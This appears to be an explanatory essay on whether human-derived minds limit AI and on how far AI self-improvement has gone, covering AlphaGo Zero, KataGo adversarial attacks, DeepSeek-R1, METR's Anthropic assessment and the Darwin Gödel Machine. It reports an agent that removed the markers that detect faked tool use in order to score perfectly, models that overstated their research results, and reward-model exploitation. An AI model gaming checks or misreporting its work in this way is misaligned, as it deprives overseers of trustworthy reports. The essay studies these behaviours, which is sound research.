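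Cannell also argued that the brain's software is efficient, because evolution refined how the brain learns while it refined the hardware. Efficient software would matter more than efficient hardware to the comparison between minds, since emulations and engineered minds could use the same chips. He noted that people can recognise objects in a tenth of a second, which gives neurons time for about a dozen steps, and concluded that the fastest possible minds would have to be brain-like. But a method that is nearly ideal for recognising objects may be far from ideal for other tasks, such as finding a proof. Cannell called the software argument "softer and less quantitative".

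### The brain learns from much less text

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 family of open language models, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At three-quarters of a word per token, a typical figure for English, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many.

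This comparison exaggerates the gap in learning ability. Qwen3 learned more than 100 languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming, which no 13-year-old knows. Children also learn from what they see and do. Each eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, so at 12 waking hours a day, one eye sends about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits in 13 years. All of Qwen3's training text comes to about 6 × 10¹⁴ bits, less than a third as much. But vision cannot be the main explanation for the gap, because children born blind also learn to speak and reason.

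A child also starts with whatever evolution has built into the brain. The human genome would fit in about 750 megabytes, which is too little to store much knowledge of the world but ample for a good method of learning. If such a method exists and engineers could copy it, AI developers would have much less reason to worry about running out of text. It would help most where data are expensive to collect, as in biology, or in a new job with few examples to learn from.

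Machines can sometimes make up for scarce experience with more calculation. In 2021 an AI called EfficientZero reached human-level scores on many Atari video games after the equivalent of two hours' play. It learned to predict how each game would respond, then tried out huge numbers of moves in its own simulation. This approach suits engineered minds because compute is usually easier to get than experience, but it works less well when the system cannot predict how the world will respond.

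### What if the brain's way of learning is the best one?

Byrnes thinks the brain's learning method is much more powerful than any used in today's AI. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, he pointed out that people went from living by hunting to building spacecraft with little change in their brains and without a more advanced species to teach them. Language models, by contrast, began by learning from what humans had already written. Byrnes also thinks most of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses one general method to learn everything from seeing to physics. If so, the method may be simple enough for a small group of researchers to discover.

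He expects an AI built on such a method to improve very suddenly. He guessed that once it could do anything impressive, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become far better than humans in nearly every field. In the research equation, this would mean that the most valuable ideas had not yet been found and were not especially hard to find.

The weakest part of Byrnes's case is that outsiders cannot check its central claim. Cannell agrees that the brain is a general learning system but believes it works in much the same way as today's neural networks. In the prize discussion, Byrnes said he thought this was wrong but declined to explain why, because the explanation might help someone build a dangerous AI. Human history shows that the brain's method is powerful, but not that other methods cannot match it. Today's methods have already taken AI some way beyond imitation.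 Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-constructed proof, not found in any textbook, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. However, mathematics is unusually easy to check, so Byrnes could still be right about work that gives slower and vaguer feedback.

If Byrnes is right, the best AI architecture would be closely modelled on the brain, which would make it a human-derived mind by the definitions used here. It would still be quite different from an emulation, because its developers could make it far larger than a human brain and retrain it like a language model, but would have to choose its drives. Byrnes separates the brain's learning systems from older parts, such as the hypothalamus, that produce drives like hunger and the wish for company, so copying only the learning systems would not reproduce those drives.

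An emulation would start with the brain's learning method, along with one adult's knowledge, habits and limited working memory. Engineered minds could adopt that method as soon as anyone discovered it, perhaps by studying emulations. If someone instead found a better method, emulations would struggle to adopt it without losing what they knew. So even if the brain learns in the best possible way, emulations might not keep that advantage for long.

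### Can humans already understand anything?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any mind could be fundamentally beyond ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he drew on the idea of a universal computer, a machine that can run any program another computer can run, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can also follow any program, one step at a time. Deutsch went further and argued that people are "universal explainers", able to create and understand any explanation that can exist. On this view, an artificial mind could be better than a human one only in speed and memory, and people could use technology to increase both.

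The part about programs is correct, but it is less reassuring than it seems. To produce one fragment of text, a language model with 32 billion weights does about 64 billion additions and multiplications. A person doing one a second, without sleeping, would need about 2,000 years. They would end up with the right fragment but no idea why the model produced it. Someone could likewise follow each step of a superintelligent mind's reasoning without understanding it.

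The claim about explanations is not a mathematical result. Deutsch's main reason for it is that science has no obvious boundary, and that believing in things humans could never explain resembles believing in the supernatural. But even if people could understand every explanation, they might not be able to come up with every one themselves, since following a proof is much easier than finding one.

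Greater speed and memory alone can also make a large practical difference. Suppose an insight requires combining two facts from different papers in a library of a million. The library contains about 500 billion pairs of papers, and a person who spent a minute on each pair would take nearly a million years to compare them all. A search engine helps if the person knows what to look for. A mind that could keep the whole library in memory might simply notice the connection.

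Speed alone is less useful than good judgement. If a problem takes ten steps to solve and there are ten plausible choices at each step, there are ten billion routes to try. A thinker whose judgement narrowed each choice to two would have only 1,024. Without that judgement, a mind would have to be about ten million times faster to keep up. Deutsch would probably answer that good judgement is knowledge, which anyone can acquire, and chess players do learn to ignore most of the moves available to them. But acquiring it also takes time, and some of it may depend on seeing more examples than one brain can hold.

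Emulations would share the extra speed, but perhaps not the extra working memory. If Deutsch is right, they could eventually understand anything an engineered mind discovered, but the engineered mind could still discover it first and move on before they understood it.

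## Do AI systems get better when they rely less on human examples?

If human ways of thinking held AI back, we might expect AI systems to improve as they learned less from people. Developers have tried training systems on fewer human examples, first in board games and then with language models. The results are only indirect evidence about human-derived minds, because the experiments changed what a system learned from, not whether its design came from a brain. A program trained entirely on human games could work nothing like a brain. A brain emulation could also learn by practising against itself, since people and animals already learn by trial and error.

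The experiments bear on one difference between the two kinds of mind. Developers can choose how much human knowledge to put into an engineered mind, but an emulation starts with a lifetime of human knowledge and habits whether its operators want them or not.

### AlphaGo Zero

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol after learning first from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random weights and the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

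1. A neural network takes in the board position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search program uses those outputs to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The search usually finds a stronger move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the player who won. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

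After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute its strength mainly to the new way of learning, which was no longer constrained by human knowledge.

The 100–0 score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same data, two of the design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo rating scale. A player rated 1,200 points higher is expected to win 99.9% of games, so the new design alone might have produced a score close to 100–0.

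AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same algorithm and architecture, though it also had human games and some hand-built features. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11, so starting without human knowledge seemed to help. But Master had already beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online, so learning from human games had not kept it near human level.

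Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same layout as AlphaGo Zero to do nothing but imitate expert moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training. Human games seem to have been useful for getting started, though not worth copying indefinitely.

### What the self-taught programs missed

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences but later tended to play variations that were new to professionals. It was oddly slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up early. Researchers have since found a much stranger gap in KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, which also learns by playing itself.

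Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. With less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against a version playing at a superhuman level, though even amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a large loop of stones around a smaller group, then capturing the whole loop, which KataGo had wrongly judged to be safe. The adversarial program still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer's help.

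Other Go programs had the same weakness as KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a web page about the research, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt among those that lose because of it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer had added hand-written examples of the loop to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker using a bigger loop won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
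- The researchers trained attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's compute, then won 81% of games at a lower search setting.
- They replaced the type of neural network with a transformer, like those in language models. It lost to the same kind of attack.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself caused the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that neither side would choose, so both copies can share a mistake for millions of games. Human games might not have prevented this, since such loops are presumably rare in them too. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator David Wu said that people also misread these shapes at first but usually grasp the idea after a few examples, whereas a network needs examples of every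 variation. KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but Wu still calls the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many combinations to cover by hand.

A more recent defeat for KataGo is easy to confuse with this one. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start and hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points with calm, territorial play, but he began it about 18.5 points ahead, so KataGo made up roughly seven points. The win was impressive, but it doesn't suggest that people have caught up.

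The loop trick is the more worrying result for self-improving AI. A system that trains its successors mostly against systems like itself could pass on a blind spot through many generations, while every internal measure of ability kept rising.

### Training a language model without worked solutions

Language models normally start from far more human material than AlphaGo did. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much of the later training could be done without such material. They took a model that had already learned from 14.8 trillion fragments of text and trained it further in two ways.

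For the first model, R1-Zero, they used reinforcement learning with no human worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic, and an automatic check scored them. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its score relative to the group:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer scores zero, and four of the 16 answers are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from a question until it gets at least one answer right.

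R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It learned to write much longer answers, check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer.

The researchers first trained the second model, R1, on a few thousand examples of readable, human-style reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next they trained it on a broader set of examples, including writing, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The middle column below shows R1 after the first round of reinforcement learning, which is the closer comparison with R1-Zero.

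| Test | R1-Zero | R1, partly trained | R1, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 25.6% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
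| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero kept a lead in olympiad mathematics and science, which fits the researchers' suspicion that human-style solutions can stop a model from finding better ones. The lead is small, though. On AIME, R1-Zero beat the partly trained R1 by about one problem in 30. Part of the lead arose because R1's training also rewarded it for sticking to one language, which made it more readable but slightly worse at the tasks. R1 was far better at following instructions and producing answers people would want, and it was also better at programming, even though programs are easy to check.

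R1-Zero also relied much more on human examples than AlphaGo Zero did. People supplied its questions and the correct answers, and its original training text included a lot of mathematics and code, much of it presumably with the reasoning written out. Guo and colleagues mention that some of the web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

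One view is that reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable at reasoning they could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts, often hundreds.

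This is less surprising given that a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning may raise the chance per attempt from 1% to 70%, but also make the model less likely to try the unusual approach that some other problem needs.

A model given many attempts can sometimes guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where luck can't easily explain it.

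In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from other families, so the result is more a warning about experiments on Qwen than a general law.

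Evidence on the other side comes from longer training and cleaner tests. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented meaningless functions that change strings of letters, so the functions could not have appeared in any model's training text. They taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two, while a model trained on correct examples of the same two-function combinations did not.

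The two sets of results may be compatible. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled both stages of training in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They found that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when the problems were just beyond what it could already do and its earlier training had included at least a little of the relevant material. Training on easy problems only makes the model more consistent, and problems it never solves provide no useful signal, as in the case of 16 wrong answers.

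The distinction between drawing out an ability and adding one also becomes less clear as problems get longer. If a proof has 30 steps and the original model picks the right step 10% of the time, its chance of completing the proof is one in 10³⁰, too low for any feasible number of attempts to produce it. If practice raises the figure to 95% a step, the model succeeds about one time in five. The proof is then effectively a new ability, even though the original model could already produce each step.

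### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI should rely much more on what it finds out for itself. They wrote that high-quality human text is running out and that it cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. They proposed agents that learn continuously over years, act in the world as well as in conversation, and judge success by measured results, such as a user's resting heart rate or a student's exam marks.

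Silver and Sutton object specifically to having people rate a plan before anyone has tried it, because those ratings can reward only ideas that already look good to people. If a person instead reports what happened, such as whether a cake was tasty, the AI can learn from recipes that no expert would have approved. Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to thought. An AI trained to imitate the thinkers of 300 years ago might have explained everything with Newton's mechanics, and would have needed experiments to get further.

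Later in 2025 two projects took parts of this idea further. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a language model write and solve its own programming puzzles, and checked the answers by running the code. The model matched or beat similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The second project changed the learning rule, which in AlphaGo Zero was fixed and written by programmers. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, including Silver, had a system work out the rule from the experience of many agents playing Atari games. The resulting rule beat human-designed rules on the Atari games and also worked well on games not used to develop it.

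In both projects, a computer supplied quick and reliable feedback, so they provide little evidence about agents learning from ordinary life. The first project also started from a model trained on human text. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may get past a shortage of human data fairly smoothly by using experience generated in simulations and the real world.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The best evidence that starting from human examples need not limit what an AI system can achieve now comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's language model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

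The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Claude had learned from human mathematics, as every leading language model has, and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows that a system that began with human text can reach a result no human expert had reached, but Claude's reliance on human work means it is not evidence that AI does better without human examples. The case is not isolated, as Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds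 of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them also in Lean.

Lean, a proof checker, can check a proof that nobody has seen before, whereas R1-Zero's training needed questions whose answers people already knew. An AI can therefore use Lean to practise on open problems too, and mathematicians can trust an argument too long for any of them to read.

### What about fields without such checks?

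Most work has no equivalent of Lean. A company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then people argue about why. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, or about 19 a second. Getting as many results from business plans that each take a year would require 4.9 million companies to try one plan each.

Developers can train another model to predict what human judges would prefer and use its scores as the reward. Guo and colleagues did this for R1's general helpfulness and found that the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring if this training went on too long. They therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. For tasks such as writing, they relied on human-made examples and kept reinforcement learning short. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving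 systems, names the quality of feedback and independent validation among the field's central constraints.

Skills learned in fields where answers can be checked might carry over to other fields. R1-Zero is modestly encouraging, because it did well on graduate-level science after practising mathematics, programming and logic. But its poor scores for following instructions suggest that the transfer was patchy. Even where transfer seems to work, a mistake could go unnoticed. Go has perfect scoring, yet nobody noticed KataGo's weakness to the loop trick until somebody looked for it. Such a mistake could last much longer in a field where nobody can score the result.

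Human examples are most useful in these fields, which might help emulations. An emulated diplomat or nurse would have years of experience that nobody wrote down, while a language model would have only the written record. But emulations would also need feedback to improve. Shulman's plan for selecting the best of a thousand copies depends on knowing which copy is best, and that is as hard to judge for emulated diplomats as for language models.

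## How far has AI self-improvement actually got?

People use "self-improvement" for three different achievements, and by late 2026 there is evidence for only the first two. The first is AI helping human researchers develop the next model faster, and there is good evidence that this happens at the companies that build AI. The second involves agents, which are language models inside programs that let them use a computer and work through many steps. Researchers have made working agents that rewrite their own programs, though the model stays the same. The third is an AI designing and training its own successor without help, and nobody has shown one that produces a better successor this way.

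### How much faster is research at AI companies?

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an AI evaluation group, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tracked the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the team as finding about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

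Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, puts the speed-up at 1.9 times, but the estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

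METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR disclosed that most of the evidence the team found most informative was removed. Anthropic's reason was that the information might help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but without the evidence readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and the company offered one team member a job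 during the work, which they declined.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in pace before or after. Including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend. Still, a year is a short time to tell a lasting change of pace from a lucky run.

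Anthropic reports in its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

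In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it. This is weak evidence, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but people may be no better at judging the time saved. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also casts doubt on the fourfold figure, and suggests that an outside group question employees who understand the different meanings of "speed-up".

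OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at about 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

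Doubling the success rate can more than double the time saved, because somebody has to check the work whether or not the agent succeeded. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. At a 23% success rate, handing over the task saves about 11 minutes on average. At 46%, it saves about 53 minutes. An agent that usually fails at a kind of task may save no time on it, so researchers can go from ignoring agents to relying on them within a few months.

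Not all useful work divides into such tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, has listed more than sixty kinds of work that go into AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also includes a November 2026 test of six leading models on tasks from the group's own work, in which none met the standard it expects of its employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, all of which would be serious faults even in a researcher who programs extremely well.

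AI capabilities are getting harder to measure as models reach the top of the available tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this problem at METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Anthropic, for example, METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because METR had too few longer tasks.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

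Writing code is only part of research. Somebody also has to choose the problem, design the experiment, wait for the computers to run it and interpret the results. Faster coding has already created a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. Some of the review is now automatic, and Anthropic estimates that if Claude had checked every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website.

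Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic assumptions to work out what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's whole output. The answer was more than a doubling, provided each line was as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree. A simplified version shows why the number shrinks so much:

output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

The exponent a measures how much code contributes to output. If a is a third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives twice the output, since 8^(1/3) is 2. If a is a half, it gives 2.8 times the output.

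More output per researcher does not bring equally fast progress either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's estimate, asking how much faster researchers must be working if models are improving twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasoned in three steps:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration, so they must be improving more than twice as fast.
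2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the labour alone multiplies the rate of discovery by only about 1.4, the square root of two. Tripling the rate therefore takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace rises over time.

Cotra's rough answer was that AI must be speeding up researchers' labour about tenfold. Staff at Anthropic informally put it at about twelvefold.

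We can check the first two steps with the growth rates given earlier. Compute for training grows about fourfold a year and algorithms improve about threefold, so the combined gain is 12-fold in a normal year and 144-fold over two years. Fitting two years' progress into one, with compute still growing fourfold, would require a 36-fold improvement in algorithms, which would take about 3.3 years at the usual rate. Squaring 3.3 gives the speed-up in labour, about 11.

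| How much faster models improve | How much faster algorithms must improve | Speed-up in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 2 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 3 times | 5.5 times | 31 times |

The table leaves out Cotra's third step and attributes the whole acceleration to AI. If AI is responsible for only 80% of it, as METR guesses, the 11 falls to about 8. METR's own estimate is a larger source of uncertainty. Accepting the 1.4 obtained with other developers' models requires believing only that AI makes researchers about four times as fast, which is what Anthropic's staff said in March.

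Speeding up labour tenfold is different from employing ten times as many people. Cotra compares the speedup to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside. No amount of hiring would have had the same effect, because additional people have to divide the work and explain it to each other.

### An agent that rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that edits its own code, and so comes closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind for a seed AI. The name refers to the Gödel machine, an older idea for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so the newer system tests each change by trial and error, as in evolution.

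It starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model, instructions, and tools for running commands and editing files. Then it repeats the following steps:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents. High-scoring agents have a better chance, as do those with few offspring so far.
2. A language model reads records of the tasks the parent failed and proposes one new feature for it.
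3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
4. The system tests the resulting child on a set of programming tasks.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents can help because a change that does nothing useful at first may make a better one possible later. The system did worse without an archive, and also when a fixed agent made the changes.

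After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a selection of problems from SWE-bench, a test in which the AI fixes real bugs in published software. The original agent had solved 20%. On another programming test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had invented better ways to view and edit files, and had learned to make several attempts, choose the best, and keep a record of what they had already tried. Many of these improvements also helped when the agent used a different language model.

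The system never changed the weights of its language model. It helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge, as a better text editor and a habit of taking notes might help a programmer. People wrote the outer loop, including the rules for choosing parents, the tests and the standard for joining the archive, and the system could not change it. If the agents had found a better way to search for improvements, they could not have used it. The system did meet part of Yampolskiy's test for recursive self-improvement, because agents that were better at coding also made better edits to themselves.

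New models have since made larger gains on the same kind of test. Anthropic notes that models went from solving a few per cent of SWE-bench to nearly all of it in two years. An agent that can edit only the software around a finished model could not achieve most of this improvement.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from pretending to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the fault, by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the pretence. The researchers could see this because they had kept a complete record of the changes, but a more capable agent might hide its changes better.

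The September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues found that self-improving systems in general have trouble getting reliable feedback. An agent can safely try thousands of changes to itself only if there is a check it cannot alter for which ones worked. Such a check is easier to set up for fixing bugs than for deciding which research to pursue.

### Can AI invent a better way to train AI?

To build a better successor, an AI has to improve how models are trained. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) tested automated search on small versions of this problem. Its system turned language models' ideas into code, ran the experiments on many processors at once, and used the best ideas as the starting point for the next batch. In one task, the system had to improve a model that had already finished its initial training. It found a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0%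 for the standard method, which DeepSeek had used for R1. The researchers also tried using reinforcement learning to make the model propose better ideas, but it mostly learned to propose simple ones that reliably worked.

Anthropic had its agents work on an open question in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to recover as much as possible of the performance a strong model loses when it learns from a weak model instead of from correct answers. Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered about 23% of this loss in a week. The agents recovered 97% over a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

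In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI set a harder test. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores may reflect recall more than invention.

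The 97% and 15% results need not contradict each other. Anthropic compared its agents with a week's work by two people, whereas Epoch AI compared agents with a method that stood out from everything else human researchers had tried. In any given year, many researchers don't have an idea that good. The tests do suggest that agents are much better at finding improvements when they have a score to guide them than at inventing new approaches.

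A score may also fail to measure what makes research good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave a well-resourced agent the central questions from two strong papers that were not yet public, then asked each paper's authors to judge the agent's work. The agent did all the engineering in both cases, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but the method avoids some problems with sending AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers are overworked and often disagree, and where nobody knows how many other AI papers were rejected for each one accepted.

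Anthropic tried to measure research judgement more directly. Its staff found 129 moments when a human researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed a model everything up to that moment and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged whether the human or the model had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. They may be more useful for catching a researcher's mistakes than for replacing a researcher who is doing well.

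In an assessment of actual work at Anthropic, quoted by Chan and Huamani, METR similarly concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. However, Anthropic's researchers had described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

### What do AI researchers expect?

Researchers predicted this pattern fairly well. Those Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also thought that an AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would speed up AI research significantly. Models have since solved most of those tests, and METR's estimate suggests that AI research has sped up significantly, as the researchers expected.

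*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* shows less agreement about what comes next. Of the 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. This could be because company researchers see more of the evidence, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join a company trying to build advanced AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced research abilities for themselves, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell which group was right.

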